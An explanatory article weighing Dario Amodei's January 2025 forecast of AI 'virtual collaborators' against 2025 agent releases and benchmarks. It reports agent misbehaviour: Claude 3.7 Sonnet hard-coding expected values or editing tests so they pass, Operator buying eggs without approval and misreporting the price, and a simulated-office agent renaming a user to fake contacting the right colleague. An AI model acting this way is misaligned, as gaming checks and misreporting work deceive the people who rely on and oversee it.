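# Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast of AI agents as "virtual collaborators"

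## What Amodei forecast at Davos in January 2025

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei made two forecasts about artificial intelligence. He suspected that "virtual collaborators", AI systems that do office work much as a colleague does, would arrive that year. He also expected AI to become better than almost all humans at almost everything within about two or three years. The deadline for the first forecast passed in December 2025, and the second has about a year left.

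Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he founded the company with colleagues who left OpenAI with him at the end of 2020. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025) that by December 2025 Anthropic was valued at $183 billion and had a strong position among business customers.

### AI agents before the forecast

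An AI agent is an AI model that takes a goal and carries out many steps with tools (such as a browser, a terminal or files), instead of only answering in text. For example, an agent can open an expenses form and fill it in, rather than just explain how.

Agents of this kind already existed when Amodei spoke. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic had released "computer use", which let its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the mouse and typing. The feature was a public beta for developers, and Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone".

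Computer use works as a loop. The developer supplies the computer and sends the model text and screenshots, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). The model uses the screenshot to choose its next action, calculates how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, and returns a command, such as a click at a certain point or a line of typing. The developer's software executes the command and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the task ends or the model reaches its step limit.

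Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook. Claude received still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. It could not yet drag or zoom. While staff were recording the launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task and began browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

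*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of how well AI agents use a computer, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop. For each task, the software starts a virtual machine with certain files and programs already open and gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent can then take a limited number of steps, 15 in the original experiments. Afterwards a script checks the machine to see, for instance, whether a shop's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a table holds the right figures. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model in the spring of 2024 completed 12.24%.

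Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, where the next-best system scored 7.8%. With up to 50 steps per task it reached 22.0%. For a forecast about office work, though, the breakdown in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* matters more than the total:

| OSWorld category | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.79% |
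| Workflows across several programs | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.27% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.36% |

Three months before Davos, Anthropic's desktop agent failed more than four in five office tasks, even with the extra steps. Each task was a single errand, far smaller than a day's work.

### What he said, and where

Amodei spoke several times that week, and what he described and how sure he sounded varied from one appearance to another. Later accounts tend to conflate these appearances.

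On 20 January, Amodei gave the keynote speech at a dinner hosted by TIME magazine. The developments he expected in the year ahead included "virtual collaborators" that operate "a lot like a co-worker". He also expected a good deal of argument about whether they were safe and whose jobs they would displace.

Amodei gave his fullest description on 21 January, when Joanna Stern interviewed him at Journal House, the Wall Street Journal's venue in Davos. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quotes him at length. He described "an assistant in your workplace that you use personally". It would write code, test it and deploy it "to some test surface". It would also talk to co-workers, write design documents, Google Docs, Slack messages and emails, and check in with its user "every once in a while". "I do suspect, I'm not promising," he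 said, that "a very strong version of these capabilities will come this year", possibly in the first half.

Amodei was less definite about his longer-term forecast. He was "relatively confident" that over the next two or three years workplace models would gradually overtake people at almost everything. But he also said "I don't know if it'll be 2027" and that it was "plausible it could be longer than that", though not "a whole bunch longer", according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*.

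In an interview with the broadcaster CNBC the same day, he dismissed "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that matches people in every area, as a "marketing term" and said he preferred "a country of geniuses in a data center". Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, a summary of that interview, reports that Anthropic aimed to release the virtual collaborator in parts, with components arriving in 2025. That is a weaker claim than "a very strong version", but it is a paraphrase, so the quoted words from Journal House should carry more weight. The summary still gives some support to the argument that Anthropic only ever planned to release parts of the collaborator in 2025.

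Amodei gave the date "by 2026 or 2027" on a panel on 23 January, the day OpenAI released its own computer-using agent, Operator. The World Economic Forum's *Technology in the World* lists the heads of NATO, Salesforce, Pfizer and Uber among the other panelists. Amodei hedged the date more than once, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025). He described his prediction that AI systems would by then be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" as "my guess, and I'm still not certain of it". As evidence, he said models were starting to match PhD students in areas like mathematics, programming and biology.

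He then presented the virtual collaborator as a first step in that direction. It would do "relatively high-end tasks in the workplace" without needing to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. It would open Google Docs, use Slack and interact with co-workers "to perform tasks over hours to days", and a person would check on it occasionally, as a manager does with an employee. He gave no date for any of this on the panel.

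(There was at least one more appearance, an interview with the editor of The Economist, which the host put online as Zurich Insurance's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025).)

### How a guess became "by 2027"

PYMNTS reported the panel accurately in *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, except that it dropped a hedge by presenting what Amodei called "my guess" as something he "believes".

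Coverage of the Journal House interview departed further from Amodei's words, because there he had declined to name 2027. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* reported that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by that year. ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* put "AI smarter than humans as of 2027" in quotation marks in its headline, and in the body it reduced his words to one sentence in which the change comes not "much longer than 2027". The article omits his remark that he did not know whether it would be 2027.

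Two outlets printed the hedge directly beneath a headline that contradicts it. Windows Central, whose earlier headline had said "within 3 years", did so in a second article, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI will surpass human smarts by 2027*. The Express Tribune did so a month after Davos in *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025). The Journal's description of the video was more careful, with only "within just a few years". A school's website reproduces that description in Choate's *Inside Anthropic's Race to Build a Smarter Claude and Human-Level AI* (2025).

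The claim changed along with the date. "Surpass human intelligence" is much harder to check than "better than almost all humans at almost everything", which is somewhat vague but can be tested by going through occupations and tasks and counting those where AI outperforms almost all humans.

Amodei's two wordings of the longer forecast give nearly the same deadline if read generously. "By 2026 or 2027" runs to the end of 2027, and three years from Davos is January 2028. A strict reader could use the early end of each range, which would make the deadline the end of 2026 or January 2027. But Amodei gave ranges, and he was still making the same forecast in a January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

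### The near forecast as a list of conditions

The near forecast is easier to check, since he described the thing in some detail. His statements come down to six conditions:

1. It writes, tests and deploys code.
2. It writes documents, Slack messages and email.
3. It deals with co-workers.
4. It works on a task for hours to days.
5. A person checks in only now and then.
6. It arrives in 2025.

A virtual collaborator is an agent that does workplace tasks over hours or days, deals with co-workers, and needs only an occasional check from a person.

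This list combines two appearances. The deadline comes from Journal House, and "hours to days" comes from the panel. It seems too generous to Amodei to conclude that he never promised day-long work by December 2025, because he used the same name for the same project two days apart, and a manager would have little need to check every once in a while on an agent that finishes in five minutes.

Other phrases are more open to dispute. Amodei did not say what "a very strong version" should be compared with. Nearly anything released in 2025 would count as very strong compared with an agent that completed 14.9% of OSWorld, but the standard would be far higher if the comparison were a competent colleague. He gave an upper limit for "relatively high-end tasks" (the Nobel Prize winner) but no lower one. Deploying code to a test surface is much easier than deploying it to customers. "Will come" could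 mean a research preview, a paid product or a tool that offices rely on, and he did not say whether another company's agent would count.

Amodei hedged his forecast with "I do suspect," which sounds like better than even odds. He gave no number, so nobody can say how much a miss should count against him. He was also forecasting his own company's product, with inside knowledge of its plans and an obvious interest in the outcome.

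### Tests that bear on the conditions

The usual test for the coding condition in early 2025 was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a human-validated selection from an older benchmark (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects (Princeton HAL, *SWE-bench Verified*). The agent gets the project's code and the report. It typically writes a small script to reproduce the fault, edits the code, reruns the script and submits a patch. The graders then run tests that came with the original human fix and that the agent cannot see. The score is the share of problems fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in October 2024, up from 33.4% for the previous version.

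Coding agents were thus much further along than desktop agents when Amodei spoke. But the test covers only writing a patch. The agent doesn't deploy it and can't ask a colleague what the report meant. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the benchmark "Flawed", which is a reason to treat later scores with caution.

OSWorld is relevant to the documents and email, but it has a similar gap. The agent can work in an email program, but no co-worker writes back with an objection. Neither benchmark provides much evidence of how well an agent works with other people, so that evidence has to come from products in use.

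For the length of the work there is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR proposed two months after Davos. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for how success falls as the human time grows. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. One can write the curve as

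$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success drops.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the month after Davos. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's time horizons for it as roughly 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a $b$ of about 1.4, and on that curve the model would finish an eight-hour task about one time in twenty. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Doubling every seven months would raise the 50% horizon from 55 minutes to about two and a half hours by December 2025. That barely reaches the bottom of "hours to days", and most managers would want better than 50% reliability from someone they check on only every once in a while. Amodei's near-term forecast was therefore bold relative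 to the trend METR had measured.

The measure has limits. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer could score every task automatically, which is not true of much office work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

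The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, which can differ from how long the agent works on it. An agent may finish a day's human work in twenty minutes, or run all night on something a person would do in a morning. Amodei's "tasks over hours to days" most naturally means the time the agent keeps working, so a long run and a long time horizon are separate evidence for the same condition.

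## January to June 2025: Operator, Claude Code and Claude 4

Amodei had said that a very strong version of the virtual collaborator might come in the first half of 2025. Three releases in that period are relevant to his timing. OpenAI released Operator in January, and Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February and its Claude 4 models in May.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, two days after the Journal House interview. It was an agent for errands on the web, such as ordering groceries or booking a restaurant. OpenAI called it a research preview and at first opened it only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a plan that cost $200 a month. (That July, OpenAI replaced it with ChatGPT agent.)

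The user only has to type a request, and Operator opens a remote browser. Its model, Computer-Using Agent, works in the same loop of screenshots and actions as Anthropic's computer use of October 2024, which was a tool for developers. The model reasons in writing before each step and stops when it judges that the task is finished or that it needs the user, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025).

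OpenAI published scores on OSWorld and on two web browsing tests, WebArena and WebVoyager. WebArena uses offline imitations of shops, forums and other websites. WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, and most of its tasks are fairly simple.

| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
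| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 87.0% | not given |

Only the OSWorld result was a large advance, and it was still little more than half the human success rate. On the web tests, the model did about as well as existing browser-only agents.

The OSWorld score is also a rough guide to how well the model worked unsupervised. One prompt that OpenAI published gave the model full authority to act and included the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Under instructions like these, the model failed about three tasks in five.

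OpenAI also tested Operator on several everyday requests, ten times each. It entered a shopping list in a to-do app and built a Spotify playlist every time. It found a suitable concert hall in eight of ten tries when the prompt explained which filters to use on the website, and in three of ten when it didn't. It formatted a few lines of text in an unfamiliar online editor correctly in only four of ten tries. OpenAI conceded that the model "is not precise at text editing", which is a serious weakness for any agent that is supposed to write design documents. Willison (2025) highlighted another of OpenAI's caveats, that the model "performs best on short, repeatable tasks" and has trouble with slideshows and calendars.

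OpenAI designed Operator to hand control back to the user often. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user took over to log in, enter payment details and solve CAPTCHAs. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. The user had to watch it work on email and financial sites, and it was supposed to refuse banking transactions.

Early reviewers found this tiring. Geoffrey Fowler, who tested Operator for a week for The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), listed its constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz used Operator to get ice cream delivered, but found that it kept muddling the details of a schedule spreadsheet. "I had to monitor it the entire time," she wrote, in a review quoted in Futurism's *Then what's the point?*. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent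 clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) called the time saved "pretty minimal" after accounting for supervision.

Some users got more out of Operator. The Decoder described one who had it message people selling pianos on Facebook Marketplace and offer to collect the pianos for $200. After some initial help, it worked by itself and logged its messages in Google Sheets. This was recognisably office work, though repetitive, and Operator was messaging strangers rather than colleagues.

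Operator's hand-backs to the user count against Amodei's condition that a person checks in only "every once in a while". He compared the arrangement to a manager and an employee, where the manager chooses when to check in. Operator instead stopped at moments it chose and waited for the user, who therefore had to stay nearby. The hand-backs for logins matter little, since a new human assistant would need passwords too. The email rules count more heavily against it, because email and Slack messages were a large part of the job Amodei described and Operator could not send an email without supervision.

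Fowler's experience suggests that OpenAI had good reason for these precautions, even if the model was capable of more than OpenAI allowed. He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, then walked away from his computer. Operator bought a dozen on Instacart for $31.43 without asking, and reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. In another test, Operator told Fowler that an internet plan cost $13 a month because it had missed the minus sign in front of a discount. Operator was hard to leave unsupervised because it interrupted too often and also failed to ask when it should have.

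Operator arrived in 2025 but met none of the forecast's other conditions in full. OpenAI hadn't built it to write software or work with a team, and its tasks took minutes.

### Claude Code

Anthropic's first agent of the year was Claude Code, which was built for programmers. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a limited research preview with a waiting list, alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

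Claude Code runs in a terminal, the window in which programmers type text commands. The programmer moves to the folder that holds a project, types "claude" and describes the job in ordinary language. Suppose the job is to fix an online shop that charges sales tax twice. The agent searches the project for the code that calculates tax and reads the relevant files. It edits the faulty lines and may write a test that checks the total on a sample order. Then it runs the tests. If one fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the edit and runs the tests again. When the tests pass, it commits the change, which saves it to the project's history with a short description. It can also push the change to GitHub, the website where many teams keep their shared code.

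The loop resembles Operator's, but the agent reads and writes only text, so it never has to work out from a picture where a button is. It can also run tests to check fairly reliably whether the last step worked. Few office tasks have a comparable check, which is probably much of the reason coding agents advanced first.

According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Claude Code completed tasks in one pass in early testing that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. The company gave no success rate. The 45-minute figure is at least plausible, since METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people roughly 55 minutes about half the time.

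Claude Code matched Amodei's description much better than Operator did. It wrote and tested code and could push it to GitHub. Pushing code is not the same as deploying it, but many teams have configured their systems so that a push automatically updates a test version of the product, and Amodei had specified only "some test surface".

Claude Code still needed a lot of attention. Anthropic advertised it as "keeping you in the loop at every step", which was sensible for a preview but the opposite of an occasional check. Catherine Olsson, who used it at Anthropic, called it very useful but said it could "still get confused". In advice collected in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, she recommended starting from a clean commit, so that users could easily discard all the agent's work, and keeping a file of its mistakes to warn it against repeating them. She also told reviewers to expect stranger misunderstandings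 than a human programmer would make.

Anthropic later studied how its own staff used the tool. According to sanand0's summary, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, six months before the study Claude took about 10 actions in a row without human input, and a task needed 6.2 human turns on average. Anthropic (2025) ran its survey in August, so these figures date from about February. A programmer who steps in six times during a task is working with the agent more than managing it. Anthropic's staff also presumably knew better than most how to use the tool, since their company built it.

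A more worrying problem was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated to make tests pass, according to Anthropic's safety report on the model, which *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* quotes. After several failed attempts at a general solution, it might write code that returned the value the test expected, or alter the test. In the sales tax example, its code could get the sample order right and every other order wrong. It often disclosed the workaround in a code comment, but a manager who only checks that the tests pass would miss it.

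### The February roadmap

The post that launched Claude Code ended with a timeline in which Claude "assists" in 2024, "collaborates" in 2025 and "pioneers" in 2027, as The Neuron's *New Claude 3.7* reports. Alex Albert of Anthropic described the later stages, writing that in 2025 Claude "will do hours of expert-level work independently" and also work side by side with its user. Anthropic expected that by 2027 Claude would find "breakthrough solutions" to problems that would otherwise have taken teams years.

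The roadmap's 2025 stage is close to Amodei's near-term forecast, but not identical. Albert promised hours of work, where Amodei had said "hours to days", and didn't mention co-workers other than the user. But Albert's "expert-level" is a higher standard than Amodei's "relatively high-end tasks", and Albert wrote "will" where Amodei had said "I do suspect, I'm not promising". The roadmap suggests that the Davos remarks were more than one executive thinking aloud, because a month later the company put a version of the same forecast, for the same year, in a product announcement.

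It is less clear whether Anthropic thought the 2025 stage had already begun. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* treated the stage as a description of what Claude could do at the time. Albert's future tense and the 45-minute figure in the same post suggest otherwise.

The roadmap's 2027 stage differs more from Amodei's longer forecast, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. A system could fulfil the roadmap by solving a scientific problem that teams of researchers could not, and still be worse than most people at ordinary jobs.

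### Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, at its first developer conference, as Goldman and Nolan reported in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (2025). Free users got Sonnet, and paying users got both. Claude Code, previously in preview, became generally available the same day.

Two additions made Claude Code more like a colleague. It could now run tasks in the background through GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs on a remote machine, so programmers no longer had to keep a terminal open. In a beta version, people could also tag Claude on a pull request, a proposed change that teammates review before it joins the main code. Claude would respond to the reviewers' comments or fix errors that automatic checks had found. This was the year's first release to meet any part of the condition about co-workers,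 though only in written comments about code.

Opus 4 was also better at keeping notes. When a developer gave it access to files, it could record key facts and return to them later. While playing Pokémon, for example, it wrote a navigation guide. Long tasks depend on such notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and otherwise loses track of what it has already tried.

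Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0% seven months earlier, and VentureBeat reported 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out that April. Anthropic also published scores of 79.4% and 80.2%, respectively, from tests in which the models made several attempts at each problem and another model chose the best one.

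These are big gains in writing patches, but they are little evidence of progress on long tasks. Anthropic sold Opus 4 as the model for work that takes hours, at five times Sonnet's price, yet the two scored practically the same on SWE-bench Verified. Either Opus had no real advantage on long work or the benchmark doesn't measure it. The second seems more likely, because each problem calls for a single patch. Opus 4 scored only 43.2% on Terminal-bench, which tests work in the terminal, where Claude Code operates.

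Anthropic also reported that both models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them. That may matter as much as the benchmark scores to anyone who wants an agent to work unsupervised. But the figure is relative, and without Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, readers can't tell how often the new models still took shortcuts.

### Seven hours at Rakuten

The best evidence for long work came from a customer. Anthropic announced that the Japanese technology company Rakuten had tested Opus 4 on a demanding open-source refactor, "running independently for 7 hours". (Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.)

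Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* reports that Kenta Naruse, a machine learning engineer, asked Claude Code to add a method of extracting activation vectors to vLLM, a large open-source library for running language models. Activation vectors are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Claude Code finished in a single seven-hour run, and its results matched those of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy. The task was labeled refactoring, but it sounds more like adding a feature.

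Naruse wrote no code during those hours. "I just provided occasional guidance," he said. The run was therefore slightly less independent than Anthropic's announcement implied, and much less independent than the "fully autonomous" work that TechTarget's *Anthropic intros next generation of Claude AI models* described. Occasional guidance does, however, match the level of supervision in Amodei's forecast. In this one case, an agent worked on a difficult task for most of a working day and met the forecast's conditions on coding, duration and supervision together.

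A single case can't show how often Opus 4 completes tasks like this. Anthropic chose the example from among its early testers and had an incentive to choose the best. If Opus 4 had only a 10% chance of completing such a task, and twenty customers each tried one, the chance of at least one success would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, or how long the job would have taken Naruse. Rakuten's own site carries essentially the same text, so there is no independent account.

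The task was also unusually well suited to an agent. The agent's output could be checked number by number against known results from a reference method, and no teammate had to agree to anything. One run is far too little evidence for VentureBeat's conclusion that AI systems could now handle complex software projects "from conception to completion".

Anthropic was more careful. It called the new models "a large step toward the virtual collaborator", implying that the collaborator itself had yet to arrive, with less than six weeks of the half-year left. The company had a commercial interest in announcing its arrival, so the use of "toward" is fairly strong evidence that it hadn't arrived. Goldman and Nolan used the term more loosely, for any agent that works autonomously on a user's behalf. By that definition the forecast had already come true, but it leaves out the forecast's references to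 working with documents, messages and colleagues.

By 30 June 2025, programmers could buy an agent that wrote and tested code, answered review comments and, in at least one case, worked for seven hours with little help. Among these releases, the closest equivalent for other office work was Operator, which still needed a person to watch when it sent an email.

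## July to December 2025: longer-running agents and tests on office work

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that could do more kinds of office work and work for longer. Researchers outside the two companies also published results on tasks that resemble a job more closely than OSWorld's do, and agents did much worse on them.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator's replacement, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. Operator had only a browser, while the new agent had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Gmail and GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). If a user asked for a slide deck analysing three competitors, the agent could read their websites, run calculations in the terminal and produce editable slides. It could also repeat a task on a schedule, such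 as a metrics report every Monday morning. Large organisations got access on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

The rules on supervision, including those on purchases and email, had barely changed since Operator. The new agent could summarise an inbox through its Gmail connection, but the user had to log in through the browser before it could act there. OpenAI warned that the agent's slides could look rudimentary.

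ChatGPT agent was relatively strong at spreadsheet work. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 editing problems taken from real spreadsheets, it scored 45.5%, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. OpenAI reported a much better result on its own test, in which experts judged that the agent's work matched or beat that of skilled professionals in roughly half the cases.

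### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Both scored far higher on OSWorld than any system available when Amodei spoke at Davos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives the Sonnet score, and *Claude Opus 4.5*, from the minor news site Neural Intelligence, gives the Opus score.

| System | Released | OSWorld |
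|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 22.0% |
| Operator's model | January 2025 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 66.3% |
| People | | 72.4% |

The failure rate of Anthropic's best desktop agent fell from 78% to 34% in thirteen months, not far above the human rate of 28%. By this measure, the forecast would have nearly come true if it had been about single computer tasks.

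The more famous claim about Sonnet 4.5 was that it could work for 30 hours. Anthropic wrote only that it had seen the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. Reporters got more detail. Field (2025) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* that the model had written a chat app similar to Slack, with about 11,000 lines of code, and stopped when it had finished. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* that it did so with minimal oversight. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) compared the 30 hours with seven for Opus 4.

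As reported, this run meets the "hours to days" condition. The agent wrote 11,000 lines in 30 hours, or about 370 an hour, which is slow for a language model, so it presumably spent much of the time testing and rewriting. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so the objection to the Rakuten run applies here too. The agent also built the workplace chat app by itself, while Amodei forecast an agent that would use such an app with other people.

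Agents probably ran for less time in ordinary use. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, one customer praised the new model's consistent performance through 30-minute autonomous coding sessions.

The same post reports that Opus 4.5 outscored every human candidate who had taken Anthropic's two-hour exam for performance engineers. Anthropic got that score by running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. With no time limit, the model tied with the best human. This is strong evidence of technical skill, and it came before the forecast's deadline, but Anthropic acknowledged that the exam does not test collaboration or communication.

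### A simulated office

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work, at least crudely, with 175 tasks at an imaginary software start-up. The agent has a computer and access to the firm's internal websites, which include shared documents, a project tracker and RocketChat, a program like Slack. Another language model plays the colleagues, each of whom has a name, a role and responsibilities. The agent has to message them to get information that the instructions leave out.

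Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. An agent completes the task only if it passes all of them, but it also gets a partial score:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + \frac{1}{2}F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Those two figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed. Usually it wasn't one small slip away from finishing.

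The agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, although many people would find the office tasks easier. Most models struggled with RocketChat and the online office programs. In one task, an agent correctly asked a colleague, Alex, who it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it gave a different user that person's name.

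The second failure is worse for a manager, who might glance at the chat log and think the agent had spoken to the right person.

The results predate Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so they probably understate what agents could do by December. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues chose fairly straightforward tasks with clear goals, and simulated colleagues are likely to be more patient than real ones. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. Even so, it is the most direct evidence from this period on how agents deal with co-workers, and it offers little support for the forecast.

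### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

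The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Sonnet 4.5 managed 2.1%, and ChatGPT agent 1.3%. Many failures were obvious even to a non-expert. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts.

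The 1.3% here is far below the "roughly half" on OpenAI's own test, but the two tests cover different work. OpenAI's included competitive analyses and amortization schedules. The index's freelance projects include architecture, animation and product design, which Amodei never listed among the virtual collaborator's duties. The index is therefore a harsh test of his near-term forecast and is more relevant to his longer-term forecast about almost everything.

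In another respect, the benchmark is too lenient, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply full automation of a profession.

Scores have since risen quickly. Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the latest published results. Import AI (2026) puts Fable 5's score at 16.1% and dates the increase to July 2026.

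Better models account for only part of the increase. The testers originally allowed $30 of computing per project, but they gave Fable 5 $150 and added a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

### Did the coding agents save time?

Coding was the forecast's strongest area, but even there the benefits were hard to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on real tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI, and the models dated from February to June 2025.

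The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested people working with AI tools, so it can't show how well an agent works alone. But its results are a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains, including Anthropic's survey of its staff.

METR published a follow-up in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR called the results "very weak evidence", partly because some programmers now withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which would tend to hide the largest gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially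 unchanged, but the first trial found that AI increased the time taken by a similar percentage.

Faster coding can also create work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 programmers, up to May 2026. Individuals produced more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. A programmer may check on an agent only occasionally because a colleague checks its work later.

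### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei had made a bolder forecast about programming in March 2025, two months after Davos. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve.

The six months ended in September. In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It had not come true elsewhere. Around the end of the year, Alphabet, which had its own models and thousands of programmers using them, put its share at about half. Amodei's original statement wasn't limited to Anthropic or its customers, so he seems to have been wrong about the date, though he may well have been right about his own company.

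An AI that wrote 90% of the code would take over only about 18% of a programmer's job if programmers spend about 20% of their time writing code, as Anthropic's head of product estimated in mid-2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, recalled that estimate in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. Dario Amodei had made much the same point in March, when he said that people would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

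### How long could an agent work unsupervised?

The time horizons METR measured rose faster in 2025 than its earlier trend had implied. METR estimated at the time that the 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly twice what doubling every seven months would have given by December. These estimates were very uncertain, however, and the range for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

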